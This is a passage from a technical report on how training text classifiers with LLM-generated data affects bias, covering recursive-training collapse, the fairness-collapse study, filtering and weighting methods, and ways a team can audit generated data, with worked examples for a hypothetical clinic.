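| Flan-T5 XL | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

The generated sentences helped the weaker Flan-T5 models most, lowered BERT's scores and made little difference to the best models. The largest gains were in rare topics that a model had failed to detect at all. For example, Flan-T5 large's F1 on housing rose from zero to 0.67, but the test set had only four sentences about housing. On notes from another hospital, the best models scored 0.02 lower on both tasks with generated data.

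Guevara and colleagues also tested for demographic bias by having GPT-4 insert descriptions such as "Hispanic" or "Asian woman" into generated sentences and counting how often this changed a model's answer. When detecting any mention, their best fine-tuned model changed its answer for 14.3% of the sentences, compared with 21.5% for ChatGPT. When detecting adverse mentions, the rates were 9.9% and 18.2%.

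The test compares fine-tuned models with ChatGPT, not models trained with and without generated sentences, so we can't tell from it whether generated data reduces bias. The best fine-tuned model for adverse mentions was trained on real sentences alone. The lower rates may come from fine-tuning on a narrow task, whatever the source of the examples.

A changed answer also doesn't show that the error rate is higher for one group. To compare error rates, the researchers would have needed to measure recall on real notes from each group. Their test set of 154 patients included only eight Black patients and one Hispanic patient.

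## What happens to bias when models are trained on generated data over several rounds?

When one model's output becomes training data for the next, a skew can grow with each round and rare cases can disappear. This can happen unintentionally, for example if a clinic lets its classifier label incoming messages and then retrains it on those labelled messages every year.

### How a small skew compounds

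*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example with photos of female health workers. Nothing in the photos shows whether the women are nurses or doctors, and the training set has twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will call every new woman a nurse. If adding the photos it labels doubles the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%, and another doubling brings it to 92%. A classifier that drew labels at random in the proportions it had learned would keep the share near 67%.

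Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on this drift. Suppose that each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with the model's labels, and that on average a model's predictions differ from its training data by at most δ on some measure of bias. The predictions can then never differ from the original human data by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the clinic's staff label 200 of every 1,000 new messages and the classifier labels the rest with a δ of 3 percentage points, the drift can't exceed 15 points. If the staff label half of the messages, the drift can't exceed 6 points.

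The limit doesn't help when δ is large. In one experiment, a model identified what people in photos were doing and whether they were male or female. For activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photos and 95% when it labelled half. The bias therefore grew despite new human labels in every round, but most of the increase was already present in the first model, before any feedback.

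The way a model chooses its output also affects how much bias grows. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences and counted quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive output. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for the most likely text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled.

### How rare cases disappear

Rare cases can disappear even if a generator has no systematic skew. The clinic's 1,000 messages include six urgent ones from older patients. Suppose that in each round a generator randomly samples 1,000 new messages, with probabilities that match the previous round's proportions, and the clinic discards the old ones. The expected number of urgent messages from older patients stays at six, but the actual number varies by chance, and once it reaches zero it can't recover. The probability of reaching zero is about 15%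 within five rounds and 36% within ten. A kind of message that occurs only once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of training rounds before a model stops producing a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. Language models used in practice can lose rare cases sooner, because common decoding settings favour likely text even in a single round.

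Researchers call this kind of degradation "model collapse", a term Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses the rare parts of the distribution, from a late stage, in which its output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

### Replacing or accumulating data

Much of the early work assumed that each round's generated data replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new generated set to it. The researchers trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. Test loss rose with each round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. More data alone doesn't explain the difference, since models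 still got worse, though more slowly, when each replacement set was as large as the accumulated data.

They also proved a result for linear regression. If the first model has an error of *E*, replacement leads to an error of *nE* after *n* rounds. Accumulation keeps it below

$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E$$

After ten rounds, the error is 10*E* with replacement and at most 1.55*E* with accumulation.

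A limit on average error still allows large errors on rare groups, since they contribute little to the average. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on celebrity faces and kept the data from earlier rounds, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse severely even when data from earlier rounds is kept.

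Counting the examples in a rare class may not reveal that some kinds of example within it are becoming less common. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on a fixed quota of new real images plus the previous generator's output, some of it deliberately perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still identified more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

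### Gender gaps over five rounds

The most direct test of bias in language models is *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* by Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026). They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies for five more rounds of training.

In the recursive version, the same model continues training on its latest output. In the restarted version, each round begins again from the same starting model, so only the data carries over. The researchers also compared two ways of generating text. With seeded generation, the model continues the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so on average only about 52% of the text is generated. With few-shot generation, the prompt contains three real biographies, and the model writes a new one for a given profession.

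To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and had it choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession *c*, they subtracted the true positive rate for women from the rate for men to get EO_c, in percentage points. They combined the 28 differences into one number:

$$\text{EO gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c} EO_c^2}$$

The main text describes the average of the squared gaps, but the appendix and figures use the square root of that average. Squaring prevents a gap that favours men in one profession from cancelling one that favours women in another, and gives large gaps extra weight.

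Each cell in the table shows the EO gap, the accuracy on professions and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human text. The human-only control kept training on the same real biographies.

| Round | Human-only | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
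| 0 | 13.2 / 80 / 42 | 13.2 / 80 / 42 | 13.2 / 80 / 42 | 13.2 / 80 / 42 | 13.2 / 80 / 42 |
| 1 | 12.6 / 81 / 40 | 15.8 / 81 / 42 | 16.4 / 79 / 41 | 17.5 / 80 / 42 | 16.4 / 80 / 41 |
| 2 | 11.3 / 80 / 38 | 15.4 / 80 / 40 | 18.8 / 79 / 39 | 17.4 / 80 / 40 | 16.4 / 82 / 41 |
| 3 | 12.4 / 79 / 36 | 15.9 / 80 / 36 | 15.6 / 78 / 29 | 14.2 / 80 / 40 | 18.2 / 82 / 40 |
| 4 | 12.6 / 74 / 35 | 20.4 / 82 / 34 | 13.9 / 77 / 27 | 18.3 / 79 / 39 | 19.7 / 83 / 39 |
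| 5 | – | 19.4 / 77 / 32 | 13.5 / 72 / 25 | 17.9 / 78 / 39 | 18.9 / 82 / 37 |

In the recursive seeded version, the EO gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Two professions account for about two thirds of the increase in the sum of squares. For attorneys, the difference in men's favour grew from 21 to 49 points. The only other option was paralegal, so the model misclassified female attorneys as paralegals far more often than it did male attorneys. For nurses, the difference in women's favour grew from 9 to 43 points because the model increasingly misclassified male nurses as physicians.

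The attorney gap had already reached 40 points after one round, while the nurse gap was still 8 points after two rounds and then grew to 16, 25 and 43. The nurse result looks more like a skew that compounds.

### Whether fairness gets worse first

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they call this "fairness collapse". The first-round results support this, since the EO gap widened by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four versions, while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points and accuracy by at most 1.3.

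Part of their argument rests on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In the recursive seeded version, it improved from 16.07 to 10.55 as the gap grew. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so a lower figure may only mean that the generated text had become more predictable, or that the model had learned its training text more closely. Perplexity also fell in the human-only control, from 16.07 to 12.01, even as MMLU scores got worse, so a lower perplexity can't show that a model is still in good condition.

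The recursive runs also don't show bias growing in a model that otherwise still worked well, because general performance fell too. By the fifth round of the seeded version, MMLU had fallen from 42 to 32, a loss of more than half the model's margin over guessing. In the few-shot version, the EO gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round, then returned to 13.45 as accuracy fell to 72% and MMLU fell to the level of guessing. The smaller gap doesn't indicate recovery, because the model had become worse at the task for everyone.

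The human-only control's MMLU score fell to 35 after four further rounds, about as far as the recursive seeded version's had by then, so repeated training on a narrow set of biographies is enough to cause most of that decline. But the control's EO gap stayed between 11 and 13, compared with 20 in the seeded version. More training on biographies therefore doesn't explain the wider gap, but training on generated ones might.

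The restarted runs give cleaner evidence because the damage from continued training doesn't build up in the model. With few-shot generation, the EO gap rose from 13.2 to 18.9. Accuracy on professions rose from 80% to 82%, but MMLU fell by 5 points. With seeded generation, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and didn't trend upward after that. One round of generated data was enough to widen the gap, but the evidence that more rounds widen it further is weaker.

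Proskurina and colleagues report no error bars, and some results change a lot between rounds. In the restarted seeded version, the overall gap fell from 17.4 to 14.2 and then rose to 18.3. Other measures of bias moved in different directions. In the recursive seeded version, the score on SoFA, a test of gender stereotypes, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. But on CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with near-identical alternatives, the share of cases where the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere, since accuracy fell for both men and women when Li and colleagues added new real biographies in every round. Larger models may also behave differently.

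### Chains of classifiers and generators

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, used images to study feedback in separate downstream classifiers. In their simplest experiment, the image generator stayed the same, but each classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned. On two sets of digits, coloured red or green to represent two groups, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 rounds. On one of these sets, the gaps between groups in positive predictions and in error rates each grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of faces, accuracy at recognising gender fell from 57% to the level of guessing within ten rounds.

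A team could miss this decline by testing each classifier only against its predecessor's labels. When Wyllie and colleagues tested this way, each classifier appeared almost 100% accurate, with no gap in error rates. The decline was visible only when they tested the classifiers against the original human labels.

In a further experiment, each generator also learned from the previous generator's images. For celebrity faces, the share of men fell from 42% in the original images to 0% in the generated ones within ten rounds, so a group doesn't have to be rare to disappear. The outcome was hard to predict. On one set of digits, the images converged on a shape like an 8, which changed the balance of the classes but hardly affected the groups. Mixing in equal amounts of real data slowed the decline considerably.

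These results may overstate the risk for language models. The generators were small image models, and the classifiers for celebrity faces were poor from the start, reaching about 60% accuracy at best. In the main experiments, all the training data came from the previous round's models.

Wyllie and colleagues also proposed a correction called STAR. For each training batch, it draws more candidates than it needs (usually 25% more), uses models to label each candidate's class and group, and tries to select the same number from each combination. It fills any remaining places with random candidates. When only the classifiers formed a chain, STAR reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, although on one of those three the gap in error rates grew again after round 15.

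STAR failed on the dataset with seven racial categories because the generator produced too few faces that weren't white. The clinic would have the same problem. A batch of 100 messages needs 25 urgent ones from older patients, but if these make up 0.6% of the messages, 125 candidates will contain fewer than one on average. STAR also helped much less when half of the training data was real. When the generators also formed a chain, applying STAR to them usually worked better than applying it to the classifiers. But repeatedly sampling a small group can put its examples through more rounds of copying, which degrades them faster.

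### When a team augments only once

If the clinic asks a fixed generator for 800 messages, trains its classifier and stops, there is no feedback loop, so skew can't compound and rare cases can't disappear over successive rounds. The comparison between replacing and accumulating data applies to later rounds, but discarding real data is risky even in a single round.

The first-round results are more relevant to the clinic. The gap in Proskurina and colleagues' study widened after one round, and most of the skew in Taori and Hashimoto's photo experiment was present in the first model. But neither study gives a good estimate for the clinic. Proskurina and colleagues replaced the real biographies with generated ones, and used the same model to write and classify them. Taori and Hashimoto's first model was trained only on human labels.

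A team that starts with one round can still create a loop later if it retrains the classifier on messages the classifier has labelled, uses generated messages as in-context examples for the next batch, or fine-tunes the generator on its own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that repeated fine-tuning creates the same loop even when the model was first trained on real data. Filtering won't necessarily prevent the damage. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that selecting generated examples for their similarity to an incomplete local dataset speeds up the loss of diversity. If the clinic has few messages from older patients, such a filter could remove the generated messages that would fill that gap.

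## Which ways of generating, selecting and weighting examples reduce the bias?

The most promising approach is to generate examples for the parts of the data where the classifier does badly, but in tests this raised performance on the worst-served group by at most 1.5 percentage points over the best alternative. Discarding or down-weighting generated examples mostly reduces the harm from wrong labels. It can't add examples of a group missing from the data, and it usually relies on a sample of real data, whose skew can carry over into the filtered or reweighted set.

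| Method | Bias it mainly addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting hard examples in weak regions of the data | Contextual bias | Real examples of each label in the region, a large GPU |
| Discarding examples that a real-data classifier rejects | Contextual bias that comes from wrong labels | A small, clean real dataset |
| Keeping texts that lie close to real ones | None directly; it removes off-target texts | Representative real examples of each class |
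| Selecting examples by how easily a model learns them | None directly | One extra round of training |
| Training on balanced classes first, then as usual | Class imbalance | Only class labels |
| Giving generated examples a lower weight | Any bias the generator adds | Real validation data to choose the weight |
| Importance weighting | Contextual bias that comes from wrong labels | A few hundred clean real examples |

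### Finding weak groups without group labels

Attributed prompts and balanced in-context examples work only if a team knows which attribute matters. Often it doesn't, or privacy rules keep the attribute out of the data. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, describe a method that finds weak regions from the texts and the classifier's predictions:

1. Train the classifier for one pass over the real data.
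2. Represent each training text by a numerical embedding of its meaning, joined to the classifier's predicted probabilities. Link similar texts and divide the resulting network into clusters, called slices.
3. In each slice of at least 100 texts, compare the label shares with those in the whole training set. A label is in deficit if its share in the slice is lower.
4. If the absolute differences add up to more than 0.1, pick the texts with a deficit label on which the classifier has the highest loss.
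5. Prompt a language model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite each of these texts with a new sentence structure and different people, places or organisations, but the same label.
6. Keep at most two rewrites per text, favouring those that get similar predictions to the original but differ from it in meaning.
7. Add them to the training set, train again and repeat, for eight rounds in total.

The number of new texts for a slice *S* is

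$$n = \min\left(80,\ \left\lceil 0.2\,|S|^{0.8} \sum_c d_c \right\rceil\right)$$

where *d_c* is the shortfall in the share of label *c*. Suppose a large clinic has a slice of 1,000 messages about falls, and 2% of them are urgent, compared with 10% of all messages. The method adds five urgent messages in the first round, although reaching 10% would take 89.

AIA² therefore reduces contextual bias by making label shares more similar across slices. A label that is rare in every slice stays rare, and a small group doesn't get more examples just because it is small. The method also counts every difference between slices as bias, even if falls really are less often urgent than other complaints.

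Rao and colleagues compared AIA² with seven other methods, including focal loss, random paraphrasing, and GroupDRO, which uses known group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. The table shows performance on the worst group, averaged over five runs. The measure is accuracy for the first three datasets and F1 for the last two, where the task is to find names and similar items in text. In the last column, the method copies the texts it picks instead of rewriting them.

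| Dataset and groups | AIA² | Best of the seven | Generating for rare classes | AIA² with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from 5 disasters | 71.8 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| Reviews of 10 companies | 80.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| Posts about 8 communities, some hateful | 57.7 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| Security documents from 7 sources | 60.5 | 60.1 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| Texts from 5 specialist fields | 63.8 | 62.5 | 60.9 | 64.2 |

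AIA²'s leads over the best alternative are about the size of the variation between runs (its standard deviations are 0.8 to 1.9), but it came first on all five datasets. More relevant to this report's question, rewriting examples beat copying them by 1.0 to 2.3 points on four datasets and lost by 0.4 on the fifth, so the generated text usually helped more than repetition. Generating text for the rare classes without considering slices did worse than AIA² on every dataset. On the disaster tweets, it also did worse than focal loss, which scored 69.5 with no generated text.

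AIA²'s advantage depends on the classifier. When Rao and colleagues replaced their usual model, DeBERTa, with ModernBERT, AIA² only matched focal loss on the reviews and the posts about communities. On the disaster tweets, it scored 69.5, against 70.2 for a method that trains twice and gives extra weight to the first model's errors. AIA² took 2.4 times as long as focal loss on the reviews and needed 72 GB of GPU memory, against focal loss's 18 GB.

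The method wouldn't help the small clinic's older patients much. Their 60 messages are too few to form a slice of 100, and a slice with no urgent messages has none to rewrite. Some of the texts with the highest loss may also be mislabelled, and rewriting those produces more mislabelled texts.

### Discarding rows that a real-data classifier rejects

The filter in *Curated LLM* uses a classifier trained on a small set of real rows, usually fewer than 100. At each of *E* checkpoints during training, it records the probability *p_e* that the classifier gives to a generated row's label. It then computes the row's confidence and uncertainty:

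$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} p_e, \qquad v = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} p_e(1-p_e)$$

The filter discards a row if its confidence is below 0.2 and its uncertainty is below three quarters of the range found in the generated data. Suppose a generated message has the label "urgent", and the classifier gives that label probabilities of 5%, 10% and 5% at three checkpoints. The confidence is 0.07 and the uncertainty is 0.06. If uncertainties range from 0 to 0.25, the uncertainty cutoff is 0.19. Both values are below their cutoffs, so the filter discards the message.

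The uncertainty condition is meant to keep the filter from discarding rows that are merely ambiguous, but it may make little difference. A row with confidence below 0.2 can't have an uncertainty above 0.16, so with an uncertainty cutoff of 0.19 the filter discards every such row.

In the tests with 20 real rows and GPT-4 as the generator, filtering changed the AUC by between −0.1 and +1.4 points on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, a census income dataset, it raised the AUC from 50.4 to 71.5, but training on the 20 real rows alone gave 77.5. Filtering can thus recover much of the AUC lost to bad generated data and still produce a worse classifier than using no generated data. The filter also discarded more rows from the generated datasets that led to worse classifiers, so a high discard rate is a useful warning that the generated data may be poor.

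A small experiment tested whether the filter removes bias. It used simulated data with two features, one of them sensitive, and no language model. The researchers drew 20 correct examples and 1,000 biased ones in which the label was reversed whenever the sensitive feature was far from zero. They compared error rates between people with extreme and ordinary values of that feature.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in true negative rate |
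|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 biased examples | 76.7% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 20 correct examples | 90.0% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Biased examples after filtering | 91.3% | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The filter removed almost all the added bias, but training on the filtered data worked only slightly better than training on the 20 correct examples. Reversed labels are also the easiest kind of bias for such a filter to detect, because a classifier trained on correct data predicts the opposite label with high confidence. The filter would probably keep GPT-4's thousands of "swimming in a pool" sentences, because nearly all of them had the right label. If the 20 real examples had contained the same bias, the filter would have favoured the biased examples.

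### Keeping texts that lie close to real ones

Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, measure how far each generated text's embedding is from real examples of its class. They generate three times as many texts as they need and keep the closest. In one version, they also convert each distance to a score from 0 to 1 and use its square as the text's weight, so closer texts count more.

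With 10 to 50 real examples per class, the weighted version raised macro F1 by an average of 2.6 points over SMOTE. The gain was 4.9 points with 10 examples per class and 0.8 with 50. But SMOTE did worse than no augmentation here, so the average gain over training on the original data was about 2.0 points.

More of that gain seems to come from the generated text than from the filter. In a separate test, using all the candidate texts beat SMOTE by 2.2 points, and using the closest half beat it by 2.7. When Schindler and Ruz applied the method to finding names in text, unfiltered generation raised F1 by 8.4 points and filtering added a statistically insignificant 0.9.

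The method did not help when there were many similar classes. It lowered macro F1 by 1.0 point on a dataset with 77 types of banking query and made no difference on one with 150 classes. A stricter version, which required each text to pass two tests, did worse. It rejected every candidate in six of nine name-finding settings, and Schindler and Ruz report that it kept only near-copies of existing data.

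Classes with an F1 below 30% gained 10.4 points on average, compared with 0.6 for those above 80%, so the method might help neglected classes. However, the real training sets had the same number of examples in every class, and the study didn't compare groups of people. It provides no direct evidence about class imbalance, sampling bias or contextual bias.

### Selecting examples by how a model learns them

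*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* also tracks predictions during training, but the model learns from the generated data itself. Confidence is again the average probability of the assigned label. Correctness is the share of checkpoints at which the model's prediction matches that label. The researchers kept a third of each dataset and trained a new classifier on it. The table shows accuracy on real film reviews with five levels of sentiment after training on text from each of four generators or on human-written text.

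| Training examples | Llama 8B | Olmo 7B | Qwen 8B | Gemma 12B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.7 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 38.3 | 58.1 |
| Random third | 37.0 | 17.6 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 54.2 |
| Highest confidence | 17.6 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 19.9 | 56.5 |
| Highest correctness | 39.0 | 38.3 | 35.5 | 42.4 | 59.3 |

Keeping the examples with the highest confidence worked for human text but often failed for generated text. The repeated score of 17.6 probably means the classifier gave every review the same label. Selecting by correctness was safer and beat training on all the data for Gemma, but training on all the data was better for the other three generators.

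These measures are poorly suited to finding bias. A false association that appears thousands of times is easy to learn, so the examples that contain it will score well. Prompting for ambiguous examples didn't help either, because the wording of the prompt had no consistent effect on how hard the examples were to learn.

### How a filter can discard the examples a team wanted

The earlier one-feature example, in which urgent messages average −1 for younger patients and −0.5 for older ones, can illustrate the effect of a filter trained on skewed real data. Suppose a generator imitates both groups perfectly and writes 400 urgent messages for each. The filter is a classifier trained on younger patients' messages, with nine non-urgent messages for every urgent one, and it discards any message to which it gives a probability of urgency below 20%.

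This removes every message with a score above −0.41, which is 28% of the younger patients' messages and 46% of the older patients', although all the removed messages were correct. The older patients' remaining messages have an average score of −1.24, so the downstream classifier learns from emergencies that are much more typical than older patients' emergencies really are.

Class imbalance in the filter's training data causes part of the problem. With balanced classes, the same filter would discard only 5% of the younger patients' messages and 12% of the older patients'. A team can also keep a fixed number of messages per age group, which removes the difference in counts but requires group labels. The older patients' messages that remain would still be too typical, so someone should read a sample of the discarded messages.

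AIA² partly avoids this problem because it compares the classifier's predictions for a rewrite with its predictions for the original text, whatever the label. If the classifier gets an unusual emergency wrong, it can get the rewrite wrong in the same way, and the rewrite will still pass.

### Balanced training first, ordinary training second

The order of training can also limit the influence of generated text. In *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning with ChatGPT Data Augmentation for Learning Class-Imbalanced Data*, Liang, ValizadehAslani and colleagues (2024) use ChatGPT to balance the classes, train only the final layer of a pretrained model on the balanced data, and then fine-tune the whole model in the ordinary way. They report that this beat ordinary fine-tuning and other leading methods on two-class and multi-class text datasets and on sorting paragraphs from drug labels.

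An earlier version of the method, *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning* (ValizadehAslani, Shi and colleagues, 2022), trained in two stages without generated text, using a loss that favours minority classes in the first stage. On film-review sentences with five positive examples for each negative one, F1 rose from 0.870 to 0.886 on the minority class and from 0.893 to 0.904 on the majority class. Using the same loss throughout training gave 0.875 and 0.896. The gain was larger at more extreme ratios and disappeared when the classes were nearly balanced.

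That minority class still had about 7,500 examples, so the experiment is weak evidence about classes with only a few dozen. A fair test of ChatGPT's contribution would keep the two stages the same and compare training on the generated examples with training using this loss.

The method addresses class imbalance and needs no group labels. If the second stage uses only real data, it may also weaken false associations from the generator, but it would reinforce any in the real data. Neither study tested for gaps between groups.

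### Giving generated examples less weight

A simpler option is to multiply each generated example's loss by a constant. Suppose a clinic has 9,000 real non-urgent messages, 1,000 real urgent ones and 8,000 generated urgent ones. A weight of 0.25 makes the generated messages count as 2,000, which lowers their share of the urgent class's total weight from 89% to 67%.

This reduces the generator's influence but brings back some of the class imbalance, because the urgent messages now have a total weight of 3,000, against 9,000 for the rest. Multiplying the weight of every urgent message by three restores the balance and keeps the same mix of real and generated text within the urgent class. The table shows the results of using these weights in the one-feature example, where the generated scores average −1.5 and the real ones −1.

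| Weight, real / generated urgent messages | Class ratio by weight | Recall, urgent | Recall, non-urgent | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1 | 78% | 89% | 83.5% |
| 1 / 0.25 | 3 | 64% | 95% | 79.5% |
| 3 / 0.75 | 1 | 80% | 88% | 83.8% |
| 9 / 0 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 84.1% |

Down-weighting alone made the classifier worse at finding emergencies. Combined with a correction for class balance, it helped slightly, but using only the real messages was best because the example ignores sampling error. If the aim is to estimate the average urgent score as accurately as possible, the best share of weight for the generated messages is

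$$s = \frac{1/n}{1/n + 1/m + \delta^2}$$

with *n* real messages, *m* generated ones and a shift of δ in the generated average. For a shift of 0.5, the best share is 28% with 10 real and 80 generated messages, but only 0.4% with 1,000 and 8,000. In practice δ is unknown, so a team has to choose the weight by testing several values on real validation data.

Weighting affects bias between groups in the same way. If older patients wrote 6% of the real urgent messages and none of the generated ones, their share of the urgent class is 0.7% with equal weights and 2% when generated messages have a weight of 0.25. Lowering that weight further brings the share closer to 6%, but cannot raise it to the 15% of incoming messages that older patients send. If the team had generated messages from older patients to correct that shortage, down-weighting them would undo part of the correction.

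### Importance weighting towards the real distribution

Importance weighting gives each generated example its own weight, according to how well its label fits the real data. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, train one model on 200 to 400 real examples and another on the generated data. For a text *x* with label *y*, the weight is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\hat{P}(y \mid x)}{\hat{Q}(y \mid x)}$$

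where *P̂* is the real-data model's probability for the label and *Q̂* is the generated-data model's. If a generated message has the label "urgent", and the two models give that label probabilities of 30% and 90%, the message gets a weight of one third. A cheaper version replaces *Q̂* with the current prediction of the classifier in training, so the weights change as it learns.

The table shows macro F1 on real test data with GPT-3.5 as the generator. The tasks are judging the sentiment of financial news, detecting irony in tweets and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

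| Training data | Financial news | Irony | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–400 real examples | 75.3 | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| Generated, unweighted | 74.0 | 76.8 | 65.5 |
| Generated, fixed weights | 79.4 | 81.7 | 70.5 |
| Generated, changing weights | 79.5 | 78.1 | 70.0 |
| Full real training set | 82.7 | 68.4 | 77.7 |

Classifiers trained on the generated data without weights did worse than those trained on the small real sample on two of the three tasks, but weighting the data made them better on all three. The weighted classifiers also used the real sample, however, and the main comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the real and generated examples together. A rival method that used the same sample to learn its weights scored 76.9, 75.1 and 66.1 on the three tasks.

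These weights don't correct sampling bias. Kuo and colleagues assume that the generator already produces the right mix of texts and that only the labels need correcting. For any given text, the expected weight is

$$\sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)} = 1$$

so texts of that kind keep the same total influence. If the generator writes too few messages from older patients, they will still count for too little.

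Correcting that would require a second weight based on group shares. If older patients send 15% of incoming messages but only 3% of the generated ones, each of their generated messages needs a weight of 5 and every other message a weight of about 0.88. This weighting requires group labels and adds no new information. In a set of 800 generated messages, the classifier would still learn about older patients from only 24, and weighting could not help if there were none.

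A model trained on real data with few older patients may also assign a low probability of urgency to messages about their emergencies. Importance weighting would then reduce the influence of those messages, which is a milder form of the error a filter would make by discarding them.

Any of these weights may have less effect on a neural network than one would expect from its size. Kuo and colleagues and ValizadehAslani and colleagues both cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which the effect of importance weights was strong early in training but faded as training continued. A team that relies on weights should therefore check the results for each group and class at the checkpoint it plans to use.

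## How can a team tell whether generated data has reduced bias in its own classifier?

A team can train two classifiers that differ only in whether their extra examples are generated or copied from real ones, then compare their errors on real test data. The hardest part is usually finding enough test items from the classes and groups that lack training examples, because they are just as rare in the test set.

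### Setting real data aside

The team should split off its test data before anyone writes a prompt. If a prompt includes a test message as an example, the generator may write close variants of it, and the classifier will then train on those variants. A prompt can also leak test data if its writer has read the test messages and describes them. All messages from one patient should be on the same side of the split.

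If the clinic holds out a random half of its 1,000 messages, the test set will contain about 50 urgent messages, about three of them from older patients. The other 500 have to supply the training data, the in-context examples and the validation data for choosing settings such as the decision threshold.

If that leaves too little data for training, the team can use cross-validation. For example, it can divide the data into five parts and train the classifier five times, each time holding out a different part for testing. For each run, the team must also generate a new dataset, using only the other four parts in its prompts.

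### Auditing the generated set

Before training anything, the team can look for the defects that earlier experiments found in generated data:

| Check | Method | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Class counts | Count examples per label after removing duplicates and errors | Far fewer than the quota |
| Group shares | Compute the coverage gap against the target population | The gap grows when the generated data is added |
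| Label and group | Compare the label shares within each group with the real ones | One group's shares move much more than another's |
| Label and wording | List the words most strongly tied to each label | A few words predict the label far better than in real text |
| Duplicates | Compare generated texts with each other, the real training texts and the test texts | Many close matches |
| Label errors | Have someone relabel a sample without seeing the requested labels | Errors concentrate in one class, group or topic |

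*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* identifies duplicates using Jaccard similarity, the number of text fragments that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The researchers removed generated texts that scored above 0.4 against another generated text or a human-written one. Partly because of this filter, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as the human datasets contained to end up with the same number.

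A sample of 200 is enough for a rough estimate of label errors. If the checker finds 10 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. The team should draw a separate sample for each class, since the rare class can have a high error rate even when the overall rate is low.

The checker should also guess the group, because the output may not match the group specified in the prompt. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, separately trained classifiers recognised the requested sex in about 85% of generated chest scans, but the requested age group in only about a third, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five groups.

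### Why a clean audit doesn't settle the question

A classifier can treat groups unequally even when the labels in its training data are balanced across them. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) calls such data "naively fair", and *Beyond Privacy* (2023) gives the same warning. Suppose half of each age group's generated messages mention a fall, and only those are labeled urgent. Both groups then have the same rate of urgent labels. But if older patients mention falls three times as often as younger ones in real messages, a classifier that has learned to flag falls will flag older patients three times as often.

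Synthetic data can also introduce a new bias, as *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022) found in cases where the real data was close to fair. *FairGAN* (2018) tested classifiers on several combinations of real and synthetic training and test data. It describes only training on synthetic data and testing on real data as meaningful in practice.

A team can't use similarity scores between real and generated data to tell whether bias has fallen either. A generator that reproduced the clinic's messages perfectly would get the best possible score and also reproduce the shortage of older patients. Data that corrects this shortage has to differ from the real data. Similarity is also a poor predictor of how useful the data is for training. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Llama's film reviews closely matched human-written ones in how easily a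 classifier learned them, but were much worse as training data. In the patent study, sets of generated text that were closer to the real patents helped more at one training size and less at another.

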